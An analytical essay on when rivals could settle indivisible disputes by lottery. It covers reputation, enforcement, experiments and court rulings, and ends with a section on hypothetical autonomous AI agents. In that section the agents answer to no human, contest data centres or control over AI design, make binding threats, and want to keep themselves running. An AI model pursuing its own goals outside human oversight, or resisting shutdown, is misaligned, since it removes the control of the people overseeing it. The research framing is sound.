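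In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) restored deterrence by making the competitors slightly unsure whether the chain is a tough one that enjoys price wars. In their illustration, the competitors start out believing that there is a 10 percent chance that the chain is tough. A competitor gains 0.5 if the chain shares the market and loses 0.5 if the chain fights, so it enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 50 percent.

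With 20 towns, the first 17 competitors would stay out, because at that stage even a chain that dislikes price wars would probably fight to protect its reputation. The 18th would enter. An ordinary chain would then fight one time in three, and if the remaining competitors saw a fight, they would raise their estimate that the chain is tough to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.25.

That is just enough to leave the next competitor undecided. But if the chain ever shares a market, all later competitors conclude that it is not tough, and they enter.

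Paul Milgrom and John Roberts reached a similar result in a companion article, using more detailed models of how firms operate. Kreps and Wilson also considered a single competitor that can return repeatedly and has its own reputation to protect. Each firm may then keep fighting in the hope that the other will give up first. A separatist movement that can revive its claim resembles this competitor.

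### Separatists who watch each other

Separatist disputes resemble the five-region example because one government often faces several groups that can see how it treats the others. Griffiths (2017), in *Who Counts?*, notes that states often fight long and costly wars to keep land of little value, which makes more sense if they also want to deter other regions from trying to leave.

Walter's *Building Reputation* (2006) examined separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 and found that governments were less likely to accommodate a movement if the country had many ethnic groups and if the land that might later be disputed was valuable. Governments that refused one challenger were also less likely to face a second or third. Her article *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006) used data on ethnic groups from 1940 to 2000 and found that groups were more likely to seek self-determination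 if the government had already given in to another group. In a later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, she argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to warn its other minorities that secession would be costly.

Toft had already linked the indivisibility of territory to precedent. A state with many ethnic groups may refuse to divide its territory, even if the land is easy to divide, because losing one region would encourage other groups to seek their own. A lottery does little to solve this problem, because agreeing to a draw shows the other groups that the state's territory is open to bargaining, even if the government wins and keeps the region.

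Chechnya shows how hard it is to test these ideas. Walter recorded no Russian concessions to the Chechens, but Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, point out that Russia gave its ethnic republics far-reaching autonomy in 1992 and offered Chechnya a power-sharing arrangement in 1997. They found 464 self-determination movements in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012, while Walter's main analysis covered 86. For the 51 movements they could compare directly, Walter recorded no accommodation in 59 percent of them. Sambanis and his colleagues put the figure at 4 percent, or 16 percent if they counted only concessions that governments had almost fully carried out.

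In the new data, governments in countries with many ethnic groups were no less likely to make concessions. This is a serious problem for Walter's claim about governments, although the number of ethnic groups is a crude measure of how many challengers a government expects. The finding does not settle whether concessions encourage other groups, because Sambanis and colleagues tested what governments granted, not how other groups responded.

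Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, tested whether territorial concessions led to new separatist conflicts between 1989 and 2004. She found no evidence that they did, either in the same country or across borders. Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, argue that the effect depends on how a group won its concession and which other groups observed it. They followed 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013. When a government gave one group autonomy after an armed conflict, the risk that another group with neither autonomy nor a share in central government would start a territorial civil war rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year. The effect had almost disappeared after ten years. Autonomy granted in peacetime had no such effect, though the difference between the two kinds of concession is only weakly significant.

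They illustrate this with India. In the 1950s Nehru's government made concessions only to moderates who rejected violence, and more groups then demanded autonomy without organising armed conflicts. In the late 1960s Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists, and violent movements spread in the northeast. A Bodo rebel leader said in 1989 that the government "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force".

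A lottery agreed before any fighting might therefore lead to more claims without leading to more wars. The losses are still large in the five-region example, where the state loses 12 to bluffers without any fighting.

Regions can also secede one after another for reasons unrelated to the government's resolve. *Domino Secessions* uses the prices of American state bonds to examine the secessions of the 1860s. Each time a state left, investors revised their view of which others might follow. But a state also had more reason to leave if others were leaving, because more states could then share the new country's costs.

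### States that have backed down

For disputes between states, the most direct evidence comes from Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They studied 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to wars. They classed a state as having a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and assumed that the effect would fade over ten years. They then checked how often other states challenged that state.

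| Compared states | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same comparison, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, compared with not doing so in ten years (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

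A bad reputation persisted after a change of leader. But yielding over other issues had no clear effect on new challenges over territory, so observers seem to distinguish between kinds of dispute.

The figure for territory is striking, but the risk it applies to is small, since most pairs of states go most years without a dispute. Some states may also yield because of a temporary weakness that then attracts new challengers. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo control for military capability, how often a state gets into disputes and lasting differences between pairs of states, but these controls would not capture every temporary weakness.

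Sceptics doubt that leaders reason this way. Jonathan Mercer argues that leaders attribute a rival's retreat to its circumstances, so the rival does not gain a reputation for weakness, though it can gain one for resolve by standing firm. Daryl Press studied crises in the 1930s and the Cold War and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted their opponents' behaviour from earlier retreats. Both groups looked at military power and the interests at stake.

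Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that a past retreat affects what others think a state's interests are, and that it matters most before a crisis begins. They cite Argentina's foreign minister, Costa Méndez, who thought before the 1982 invasion of the Falklands that Britain would not use force, because it had preferred to make deals since Suez in 1956 and had recently given up Rhodesia. Someone who studied only the crisis after the invasion would find no mention of this. The reply is persuasive that researchers should look for evidence from before a crisis, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a leader who talks only about interests could still be relying on reputation.

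The disagreement has narrowed since then. In *When the World's at Stake*, published by War on the Rocks, a critic accepts that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denies that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* says scholars increasingly agree that reputations exist and belong to both states and leaders. It adds that leaders can gain a reputation abroad from what they do at home. If so, foreign rivals might also take an interest if a leader drew lots with domestic separatists.

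### A draw compared with a deal or a court ruling

None of these studies includes a dispute settled by lottery. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also left compromises out of their main measure, because observers could see a compromise as either strength or weakness. The fifteenfold risk therefore applies to states that gave way over territory without a fight, which a state does not do by accepting a lottery with even odds.

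In the running example, A would lose 20 by fighting, but suppose outsiders do not know this. If A accepts an even draw in place of an even war, they learn very little about its resolve, because a state that would lose only 1 by fighting would also prefer the draw, worth 50, to the war, worth 49. If A accepts a draw with a 35 percent chance of winning, outsiders can work out that it would lose more than 15 by fighting, and the next rival can demand more. Outsiders would learn the same if A accepted 35 percent of the land in a negotiated deal. On this reasoning, a draw at the odds of war should damage A's reputation less than a bad deal, as long as outsiders know those odds.

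But future challengers also learn that a threat was enough to get a lottery, which is useful to those who are bluffing. A negotiated deal can hide this better. The government can say that it received something in return, or give the region language rights and tax powers that would not suit anyone else. The odds in a lottery are harder to disguise because they are a single number that the next claimant can cite.

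Unlike a draw, a court discourages baseless claims, because it looks at the evidence. Suppose the serious claimant in the five-region example would have a 30 percent chance of winning in court and each bluffer 2 percent. If the state let all five sue, it would lose 10 × (0.3 + 4 × 0.02) = 3.8 on average, compared with 15 from the draws. But a court prevents war only if the claimant that would fight also has a good legal case. A serious claimant with a 2 percent chance in court would expect 0.2 from suing and 1 from a war, so it would still prefer to fight.

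A court might not remove the fear of further demands, though, since a court order did not reduce that fear in the Indian survey about fictional islands.

### Rules for limiting new claims

In the five-region example, an entry fee meant to keep bluffers out would drive out the serious claimant first. A 30 percent draw is worth 3 to each claimant. War is worth 1 to the serious claimant, so it would rather fight if the fee were above 2, while the bluffers would pay up to 3. A fee just below 2 would still help, because the state would collect almost 10 from the five claimants and reduce its loss from 15 to just over 5. That is less than the 9 it would lose by fighting, though a poor rebel movement might not have the money.

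To keep out bluffers but not the serious claimant, the state needs a test that makes bluffers spend more. Suppose it grants a draw only to claimants that have already spent four fifths of what they would spend on a war. A bluffer would have to spend 3.2 for a draw worth 3, so it would stay away. The serious claimant would spend 1.6 and be left with 1.4, which is better than war. The state would lose only 3. But a group could hardly spend that much on a conflict without doing some fighting, and Bormann and Savun's results suggest that rewarding the fighting would encourage others to rebel.

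The state could instead limit which groups may ask for a draw. Sambanis and colleagues suggest that independence for Puerto Rico, an unincorporated territory, would not necessarily set a precedent for Alaska, Hawaii or Texas, which are full states. In earlier work that Bormann and Savun describe, Griffiths argues that a movement's success depends on how many other challengers have their own administrative units, not on the total number of challengers. If a rule of this kind excluded three of the four bluffers, the state would lose 6 by granting draws to the other two claimants, which is better than fighting. This would work only if the excluded groups believed that the government would not make another exception.

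A bar on repeated claims deals with a different danger, that a claimant could ask for a new draw each time it lost. If the claimant had a 30 percent chance of winning each draw, the state would have only about a 34 percent chance of still holding the region after three draws. A bar would keep that chance at 70 percent if the loser obeyed it. The bar would have to cover the region and not just the claimant, because a movement that lost could come back under a new name.

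## Making the loser accept the result

Suppose the two governments have held the lottery, A has won, and B's leaders have explained the loss at home. B still has its army, and the war it agreed to avoid is still worth 30 to it. B now has to decide whether to let A have the prize.

### What it takes to hold the loser

An even split leaves each side with 50. A war is worth only 30 to either side, so an attacker would lose 20 by starting one, and the split therefore needs no judge or guarantor. The loser of a lottery gets nothing and would gain 30 by going to war.

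Any split between 30 and 70 would hold in the same way. A draw for the whole prize gives each side an average share within that range, but the actual result always falls outside it because the winner takes everything.

Let L be what the agreement leaves the loser, W what a war is worth to it after the draw, and K everything it would lose by breaking its word, such as trade, allies or the chance of future agreements. The loser keeps the agreement if

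L + K ≥ W.

After an even split, L is 50, so the agreement holds even if K is zero. After a draw, L is zero, so K has to be at least 30. Both sides must face a penalty that large, since either could lose. If only A faced one, B would fight after losing, so A should refuse to sign. B should likewise refuse if only A's legislature votes after the draw.

The winner could raise L by paying the loser 30. But a side that can pay 30 could probably have bought the prize outright.

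Unequal strength makes the problem worse. If A would win a war 80 percent of the time, fighting is worth 60 to A and nothing to B. In a lottery with the same 80 to 20 odds, B would accept a loss without any penalty for refusing. But A would lose one draw in five, and would then accept the result only if refusing carried a penalty of at least 60.

More destructive wars make it easier, as the table shows for an even draw.

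| Cost of war to each side | War value | Gain from a draw over war | Penalty needed to hold the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The loser's temptation to fight cannot fully explain why states avoid lotteries. If it did, lotteries should be most common between rivals for whom war would be ruinous, but India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, have never drawn lots for Kashmir. One reason may be that a state that already holds the disputed territory doubts anyone would start such a war, and so sees no need to gamble.

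Future dealings can supply part of the penalty. Suppose that if B breaks its word, it will have to fight A over every later dispute instead of drawing lots. Each of those disputes would then be worth 30 to B instead of 50. Two more disputes of the same size would be enough to make B accept losing today's draw, or three if B gave each one 80 percent of the weight of the one before. Mafia families might expect that many, but few pairs of neighbouring states would.

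### Powell's reclassification

Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fight: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes. Powell argues that the third is a form of the second. States could always agree to a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning the prize as a war would, without the destruction. If they fight over an indivisible prize, he argues, it is because they cannot trust each other to keep that agreement.

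Indivisibility still matters in this account, because when a prize can be split, there is an agreement that both sides will keep without being forced. In the running example, war requires both that the prize is indivisible and that nothing can hold the loser to the result. Calling this a commitment problem emphasizes only the second condition. There is a practical reason to do that, since outsiders can sometimes guarantee an agreement but cannot make a throne divisible.

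Powell warns that "commitment problem" could become a catch-all label that explains little if the inability to commit led to war in a different way each time. He argues that a shared mechanism, large and rapid shifts in power, explains preventive wars, surprise attacks and wars over things that bring power.

A lost draw does not fit this mechanism well, because both armies are as strong the day after the draw as the day before. Only the right to the prize has changed hands. Spaniel and colleagues also model wars that start without any shift in power, and they see a close connection between their model and indivisibility. A lottery's commitment problem therefore seems to differ from the kind caused by shifting power, and Powell's evidence about that kind does little to show how common the lottery problem is.

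The exception is a prize that brings military strength, such as the Golan Heights, one of Powell's examples. Suppose that handing over the heights would cut B's chance of winning a war from 50 to 10 percent. Once A's troops were in place, war would be worth −10 to B, so B would not attack. But until the handover, war would still be worth 30 to B, and B would know that this was its last good chance to fight. The agreement would be most likely to fail between the draw and the handover.

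### Champions and commissioners

The most famous agreement of this kind comes from ancient Greece. Sparta had occupied Thyrea, a district belonging to Argos, and the Argive army marched out to defend it, supposedly around 550 BC (Ancient World Magazine, *The Battle of the Champions*). Herodotus writes in his *Histories* (1920 translation) that the two armies agreed to have 300 men from each side fight, with the land going to the winners' city. Everyone else was to go home so that neither army could step in if its men were losing.

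By nightfall only three of the 600 were alive. The two Argives, Alcenor and Chromios, thought they had won and ran home to Argos. The one Spartan, Othryades, stripped the Argive dead of their armour, carried it to his camp and stayed at his post. When the armies returned the next day, both sides claimed victory, the Argives because more of their men had survived and the Spartans because the Argives had left the field. The argument turned into a full battle, which Sparta won after many had died on both sides.

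Neither side thought it had lost, so this was not a case of a loser refusing to accept defeat. The agreement had no rule for deciding between a side with more survivors and a side that held the field, and there was no referee. Drawing marked balls would have avoided that problem. The duel was not a lottery either, because nobody had agreed on the odds and the fighters could influence the result.

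The story does support Powell on another point, because each side had lost only 300 men and could still fight as soon as they disagreed. Sending the armies home kept them from interfering in the duel but did nothing to make the loser accept the result. Even the full battle did not end the dispute. Herodotus writes that the Argives shaved their heads and put a curse on any man who grew his hair before they recovered Thyrea. He was writing about a century later, so the details are uncertain.

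The lots in the Jay Treaty took longer to have their effect. The side that lost the draw for the fifth seat on a claims board could expect to lose close votes for as long as the board sat, so it had plenty of time to reconsider. The treaty came into force in October 1795. According to the notes to *Amity, Commerce, and Navigation (Jay Treaty)*, an explanatory article supplemented the article on the St. Croix in 1798, and a convention of January 1802 supplemented those on debts and captured ships. The original procedure therefore did not settle the money claims by itself, but the two governments responded by negotiating again.

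### Coin flips that the loser could ignore

An experiment can show what losers do when the result is clear and nobody enforces it. For *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough and colleagues put 198 students in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In each round, a pair disputed a prize of 100 francs, worth one dollar. A computer flipped a fair coin to assign the prize, and each player then agreed or disagreed with the result. If either disagreed, both had to spend francs on a contest for the prize.

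The players were equally strong, so in theory each should spend 25 on the contest and expect a net gain of 25. A loser who accepts the coin toss gets nothing, so the standard prediction is that losers never accept it.

In one version, every pair saw the coin flip. In another, the flip took place only if both players asked for it. In the third, both had to ask and each then paid 5 francs. The figures below cover rounds 5 to 29, leaving out the unsettled early rounds and the last one.

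| | Flip imposed | Flip by choice, free | Flip by choice, 5 francs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 44 | 62 | 92 |
| Rounds in which the pair saw a flip | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds settled without a contest | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| Average earnings per player, in francs | 37.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Between 22 and 42 percent of losers refused the result, depending on the version of the experiment, although the theory predicted that all of them would. This is encouraging for lotteries, but accepting a loss cost a student only about 25 cents.

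The students also had a reason to think ahead. A loser who refused could gain about 25 francs immediately, but would give up 25 in each remaining round if the partner then refused every later flip. With several rounds left, accepting is the better choice. Strictly, this reasoning breaks down as it does in Selten's chain-store example, because everyone knew which round was the last. Kimbrough and colleagues mention that people often cooperate in repeated games anyway, to build a reputation or avoid retaliation. The experiment had no version in which partners met only once, so it cannot show how many losers would accept a result if they didn't expect to face the same partner again.

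Choosing the coin flip did not alone make losers more willing to accept its result, since the difference between 58 and 61 percent was not significant. This counts against the idea that a government will feel bound by a draw just because it agreed to one. Losers who had paid for the flip did accept the result more often. Kimbrough and colleagues think the fee worked mainly as a signal, because players who meant to ignore a loss had little reason to pay it. They found no sign that winners punished refusals by spending more in the contest. They could not rule out that some losers accepted so that their 5 francs would not be wasted.

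But the fee also deterred most pairs. Only a quarter of rounds included a flip, so pairs avoided far fewer contests overall. A demanding entry requirement for a lottery between states might likewise select the pairs most likely to keep the agreement and deter the rest.

None of these flips was binding, whereas the computer enforced the result in the earlier experiment with 180 students. In the more balanced version of that experiment, 40 percent of rounds ended in a contest, always because somebody had refused to flip. When the flip was free, optional and not binding, 59 percent of rounds did. About half of those contests happened because the pair never flipped, and the rest because someone rejected the result. The lack of enforcement probably explains some of the gap, but the comparison is rough because the experiments also differed in the players' relative strength, how long partners stayed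 together and how much the prize was worth.

### Rulings that leave the loser with nothing

The compliance condition may seem too strong, because it also applies to court rulings. When a court awards an island to A, B gets nothing and still has an army, just as if it had lost a lottery. If losers with a war value of 30 always fought, states would regularly defy one-sided rulings on territory. And if arbitration helps only when it is binding, as Powell argues in the case of firms, then arbitration between states should be about as useless as a lottery.

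Yet the count of territorial claims by Frederick and colleagues shows that some rulings do end disputes. Their figures do not give a compliance rate, because a claim that the loser kept pressing after a ruling would not count as settled by it. Some of the rulings also divided the territory, as the one between Bahrain and Qatar did, so the loser still got something. Even so, the figures show that states can sometimes bind themselves.

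The condition only compares the penalty for defying a ruling with the value of going to war, so it does not imply that claim. A government that would gain 5 from a war will accept an unfavorable ruling if it would lose 6 by defying it. But nobody can observe the penalty directly. If researchers infer a high penalty whenever a state complies and a low one whenever it defies the ruling, the theory can explain any outcome. To test it, they would have to estimate before the ruling what the loser would forfeit in trade, aid or alliances by defying it.

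Selection probably explains part of the difference between courts and lotteries, because governments that go to court may mostly be those with little to gain from a war. They would resemble the students who paid 5 francs for the coin. If selection explained the whole difference, the same governments would also accept the result of a draw, and the good record of compliance with rulings would not be evidence of anything special about courts.

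But a court can also discourage the loser from fighting in ways that a draw cannot. If the judges expect B to fight if it gets less than 30, they can give B part of the land, or fishing rights and access if the land must stay whole. This raises L. Nobody can adjust the result of a lottery to suit the loser without giving up the lottery. Two governments could arrange a consolation prize before the draw, but they would have to agree on its size themselves, whereas a court can decide that for them.

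A ruling may also raise K. It gives other governments a reasoned statement of who owns the island, which they can cite when pressing the loser to comply. If B defies a draw, other governments can say only that B broke a promise, and B may answer that its claim was better. A state that often uses a court also has an interest in keeping it effective, because it may win the next case. No such institution exists for lotteries, so the loser of a draw has nothing comparable to protect.

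A draw does make it clear to everyone who won, which the Argives and Spartans could not agree on, so outside powers that had promised to punish a defiant loser would know whom to punish. Each side could also leave a deposit with a third party, or let an automatic system transfer it. In the running example, the deposit would have to be at least 30, close to a third of the value of the prize. Two governments that can each raise that much money could often use it to settle the dispute without a draw.

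## Judging which obstacles would remain between AI agents

Suppose that A and B are AI agents that have their own goals and answer to no human. The prize might be a data centre or control over the design of the next generation of AI systems, and the fight might be a series of attacks on each other's computers. As before, an even draw is worth 50 to each agent and a fight is worth 30.

A dispute between AI agents with no people involved is hypothetical, since today's agents mostly work for people. But considering one helps separate the explanations that depend on human politics from those that would apply to any two rivals.

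| Why a lottery might fail | Feature it depends on | Would an AI agent with its own goals have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sides disagree about the odds | Private information about strength | Yes, unless the agents can inspect each other |
| Dividing or paying would do better | A prize that can be shared, or something to pay with | Often, but then there is no need to fight either |
| A fight weakens the loser and a draw does not | Strength that can change | Yes, and it may change faster |
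| A side overrates its control over a fight | Biased judgement of its own chances | Uncertain |
| The leader fears losing office | Someone who can remove the leader | No |
| Legislators or voters refuse | Others whose consent is necessary | Not a single agent; uncertain for a group |
| The public wants a reason | People to whom the decision-maker owes one | No |
| The prize is sacred | A rule against trading or risking it | Uncertain |
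| Giving way invites new claims | Future rivals who are watching | Yes |
| The loser would do better by fighting | Conflicting aims and no binding agreement | Yes, unless the agents can bind themselves |

### Leaders, voters and publics

No one can vote a single AI agent out for losing a lottery, so it doesn't need to protect its position by choosing a fight worth 30 over a lottery worth 50. It also doesn't need a legislature's consent or have to explain the result to anyone.

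A group of AI agents might face some of these obstacles if it copied the human institutions that create them. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests that AI systems could form something like a government, with online polls for joint decisions and digital banking to pool their money. An agent leading such a government might fear losing its position after an unlucky draw, and the members could vote against ratifying the agreement.

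AI agents would often have better options than a lottery, such as dividing computing time by the hour or paying each other. Some disputes would be harder to compromise on. Goldstein's examples are whether humans may switch off an AI system and whether the system may improve itself, since even limited permission to improve gives it some extra power. He writes about conflict between AI and humans, but two AI agents could also dispute whether one of them may improve itself.

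### What any two rivals would face

Suppose two agents dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Each agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the agent itself knows which. A strong agent always beats a weak one, and equally matched agents have even odds. A strong agent therefore has a 75 percent chance of winning, so a fight is worth 75 − 20 = 55 to it. Because a weak agent can claim to be strong, an agreement that always keeps the peace has to offer each agent at least 55, which adds up to more than the prize.

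*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes the general result, by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay. When agents have private information about their strength, a settlement that always works exists only if war would do enough damage to them. In this example, the damage to each agent would have to be at least 25.

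Better reasoning would not remove the problem, because a weak agent that reasons very well would still gain by passing for a strong one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) points out that such failures come from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not solve them.

But AI agents might be able to prove their strength by letting each other inspect their code. If both agents in the example did this, a weak agent would give way to a strong one, and equals would hold a lottery with even odds. Before learning its rival's strength, a strong agent would expect 75 and a weak one 25, each 20 more than it would expect from fighting. Strong agents would want to be inspected, so a rival could take a refusal as a sign of weakness.

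Some strengths are lost once they are inspected, though. If A's advantage is that it knows of a flaw in B's software, B can repair the flaw as soon as A reveals it. Hammond and colleagues cite work on agents that reveal private information only if they are guaranteed not to end up worse off for doing so, but that guarantee would itself have to be binding.

Changes in strength could also be a greater problem for AI agents than for states. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities may improve in sudden jumps, and that AI systems may speed this up by improving themselves. In Powell's model, when a war destroys 40 percent of the prize, a side attacks a rising rival only if the rival's chance of winning will soon rise by more than 67 percentage points. If a fight between AI agents destroyed 5 percent, a rise of just over 5 points would be enough. Nobody knows how destructive such fights would be,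 but Hammond and colleagues warn that growing skill at cyberattacks could reduce the losses from conflict if defences do not keep up.

Reputation would matter wherever agents expected further claims, and software might make claims very easy to file. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later and cancel the rest. An agent could file claims against its rivals in the same way. In the earlier example of five regions, the state lost 3 by granting a 30 percent draw to a bluffing claimant, and a state facing thousands of automated claims could not sustain that policy.

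Many agents may also run on the same few models. If one agent gives way, rivals may conclude that others running on the same model would too, which gives each agent a reason to protect their shared reputation.

A reputation for keeping agreements could help, because an agent that refused to accept a lost draw would find fewer partners later. But this works only if others can recognise the agent, since it could otherwise break its word and come back under another name. Hammond and colleagues note that people can create and delete agents easily, and they suggest unique identifiers as a basis for reputation systems.

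### Sacred goals, false confidence and factions

An AI agent could value a prize enormously without treating it as sacred. Like a person, it would refuse to replace an even fight with an even lottery only if it had something like a rule about its own conduct, such as never signing an agreement that could give the prize away.

Developers might build in such a rule, or an agent might learn it from human writing. Hammond and colleagues list human tendencies that models might learn this way and that can make bargaining harder, including vengefulness and the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Neither is a sacred value, but a model could learn to refuse to trade certain things in the same way.

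An agent might also adopt such a rule to get better terms. Suppose A can change its own code and prove to B that it will fight rather than accept less than a 65 percent chance in a draw. B can get 35 from the draw or 30 from fighting, so it should accept. A's rule would work as a threat, even though it would look like devotion to the prize. Unlike the absolutists in the study by Ginges and colleagues, A would not become angrier if B offered it money, so a failed offer would do no further harm.

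Some evidence suggests that language models can write as if they controlled chance events. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) classifies what models wrote while playing slot machines, and one of its categories is the illusion of control. Its examples come only from high-risk settings, so they don't show how often models write this way. A model might also write like a gambler because it learned from gamblers' writing, and still estimate its chances in a fight correctly.

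Training can cause overconfidence in other ways. Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent trained to negotiate against opponents who all bargain alike may be badly overconfident when the stakes are high. But they also say that reliable AI systems might judge conflicts better than people, because they can take in more information and give well-calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty. In the running example, some error is tolerable because an acceptable draw exists as long as the agents' estimates of their own chances add up to less than 140 percent.

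Whether a group of AI systems would have factions depends largely on what its members want. Goldstein's analysis covers a single powerful agent, a swarm of identical agents, and a union of different AI systems that cooperate under some agreement. He thinks these differences in structure matter less than the strategic situation. For lotteries, structure could matter a good deal, because every member that can fight on its own has to accept a loss.

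Suppose a group has 100 members, each with a 99 percent chance of accepting the result if the group loses the draw. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is only about 37 percent. If they are copies that always reach the same decision, it is 99 percent. But one member in a hundred could probably do less damage than a rebel commander who takes a third of the army with him, so a rival might still agree to a draw with the independent group.

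Even identical copies of an AI agent could disagree. Hammond and colleagues distinguish between agents that want the same outcome and agents that each want the same thing for themselves. Copies that all want to cure a disease have no reason to quarrel over which of them does it, but they could become rivals if each wanted to keep itself running and there were too few computers to run them all.

Training could also create an obstacle that is missing from the table. Hammond and colleagues suggest that spite and aggression could emerge in systems that developers select for outperforming other agents. Suppose each agent subtracts s times its rival's result from its own. A fight is then worth 30 × (1 − s) to each agent, and an even draw is worth 50 × (1 − s). Each agent prefers the draw if s is below 1 and the fight if s is above 1. At exactly 1, it cares only about finishing ahead of its rival,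 and both options are worth 0.

Models seem to differ in how well they cooperate. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of AI agents played a repeated game in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Those running on OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70 percent and declined, and those on Google's Gemini were often below 60 percent. These models are now old, so the ranking means little, but they had similar capabilities, which suggests that capability alone does not determine cooperation.

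### Drawing lots with a war simulator

Research on conflict between AI systems has briefly considered lotteries for indivisible prizes. Clifton adapts Powell's argument to two countries that dispute a territory and both trust the same war simulator. They give the territory to the winner of one simulated war and so avoid the losses of a real one.

A good simulator has one advantage over a coin because some of its runs would end in a stalemate or a partial victory. The two sides would therefore not have to negotiate how many lottery slips to mark "no change".

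Because a simulated war could settle disputes over indivisible prizes, Clifton concludes that such prizes are a less plausible cause of war between rational agents than private information or the inability to make credible promises. Goldstein also emphasises those two causes, as do Hammond and colleagues. All three works build on the same theory of war by Fearon and Powell, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

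Clifton also argues that agents who disagree about who would win a war will probably disagree about which simulator of the war to trust, and bargaining over the simulator could fail just as bargaining over the prize did. A trusted third party could estimate the odds from public data, but the agents would have to agree on the third party too. The simulator would also need accurate information about each agent's strength, and a weak agent has reason to hide its own.

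Clifton is not confident that AI systems would use peaceful bargaining methods by default. Training could give them bargaining habits like those of humans. There might be several possible peaceful agreements, with the agents holding out for different ones. Some methods might also depend on design decisions that developers make years earlier, such as how transparent a system is to its rivals.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) treat the need for intervention as an open question in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* They list several conditions that must hold for technical work to reduce conflict between systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. If capable agents could be relied on to find, by themselves, a lottery with the same odds as fighting but none of the damage, there would be little need for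 this work.

### Agents that can bind themselves

The optimistic argument is that AI agents would find a way to settle disputes by lottery. In Powell's account, the difficulty is trusting the loser to comply. States cannot rewrite themselves to solve this, but an AI agent might be able to make itself unable to fight after losing and prove this to its rival. If both agents did so, the loser could not fight even though war was still worth 30 to it, and each agent would gain 20 by choosing the lottery.

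This is a good answer to the problem of compliance. But an agent that can bind itself to accept a loss can probably also bind itself to make a demand. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it makes threats more believable as well as promises.

Suppose each agent can commit, before talks begin, to fight unless it gets a draw with at least a 60 percent chance of winning. If neither does, they hold an even draw. If only one does, the other should accept a 40 percent chance, which is better than fighting for an expected 30. If both do, they fight. When each agent expects the other to commit half the time, committing is worth

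0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45,

and not committing is worth

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 45.

Neither agent can then do better by changing its behaviour, and they fight a quarter of the time. If the demand is for 69 percent instead, then by the same reasoning each agent commits 95 percent of the time, and they fight in about 90 percent of cases. Peace is also possible if one agent commits and the other gives way, but each would want to be the one that commits. Clifton discusses the danger of such a commitment race, as do Hammond and colleagues.

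*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) supports this worry with a mathematical model of bargaining between any two players. Each player can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a share of something divisible, and incompatible demands destroy it. When there is only one round, a player that commits always demands everything. If the players bargain repeatedly and the last peaceful division becomes the default for the next round, patient players can avoid almost all the waste, though the model shows only that this outcome is possible. Two AI agents with a single dispute over something indivisible seem closer to the single-round version.

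Clifton proposes a more careful commitment, in which an agent fights only if its rival refuses a fair division and both agents use the same rule to work out what is fair. Applied to a lottery, this could mean that each agent fights only if the other refuses an even draw. Each would then expect 50, which is better than the 45 it would expect if both committed to demanding 60 percent. Clifton warns that the plan can fail if the agents use different rules or make slightly different estimates. If A calculated its fair share as 52 percent and B calculated its own as 49, their demands would add up to 101 percent and they would fight.

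Different training could easily produce such a mismatch. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models were trying to clear a path, whereas agents in a dispute would also have a reason to prefer the rule that favoured them.

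Human law deals with part of this problem by enforcing only some commitments. Clifton points out that courts enforce contracts, but the law does not usually let someone who makes a threat ask to be locked up for failing to carry it out. Two agents with no authority above them would have nobody to rule out such commitments. They could agree to make no binding commitments except to accept the results of draws, but each would have to trust that the other had not already committed to a demand.

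Binding agreements can also be too rigid. If the agents discovered after the draw that the random number generator was faulty, an agreement with no exceptions would still give the prize to the wrong winner. Hammond and colleagues suggest research on agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. In a lottery, renegotiation would have to be very limited, because the loser always has a reason to claim that circumstances have changed.

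There is also evidence that AI agents may not behave as intended. Goldstein notes that Google DeepMind keeps lists of almost 100 documented alignment failures, in which AI systems departed from what their designers wanted. Those systems had not made a bargain, so the cases are weak evidence of how an agent would treat an agreement it expected to gain from. But a rival would still want more than the agent's promise before agreeing to a lottery.

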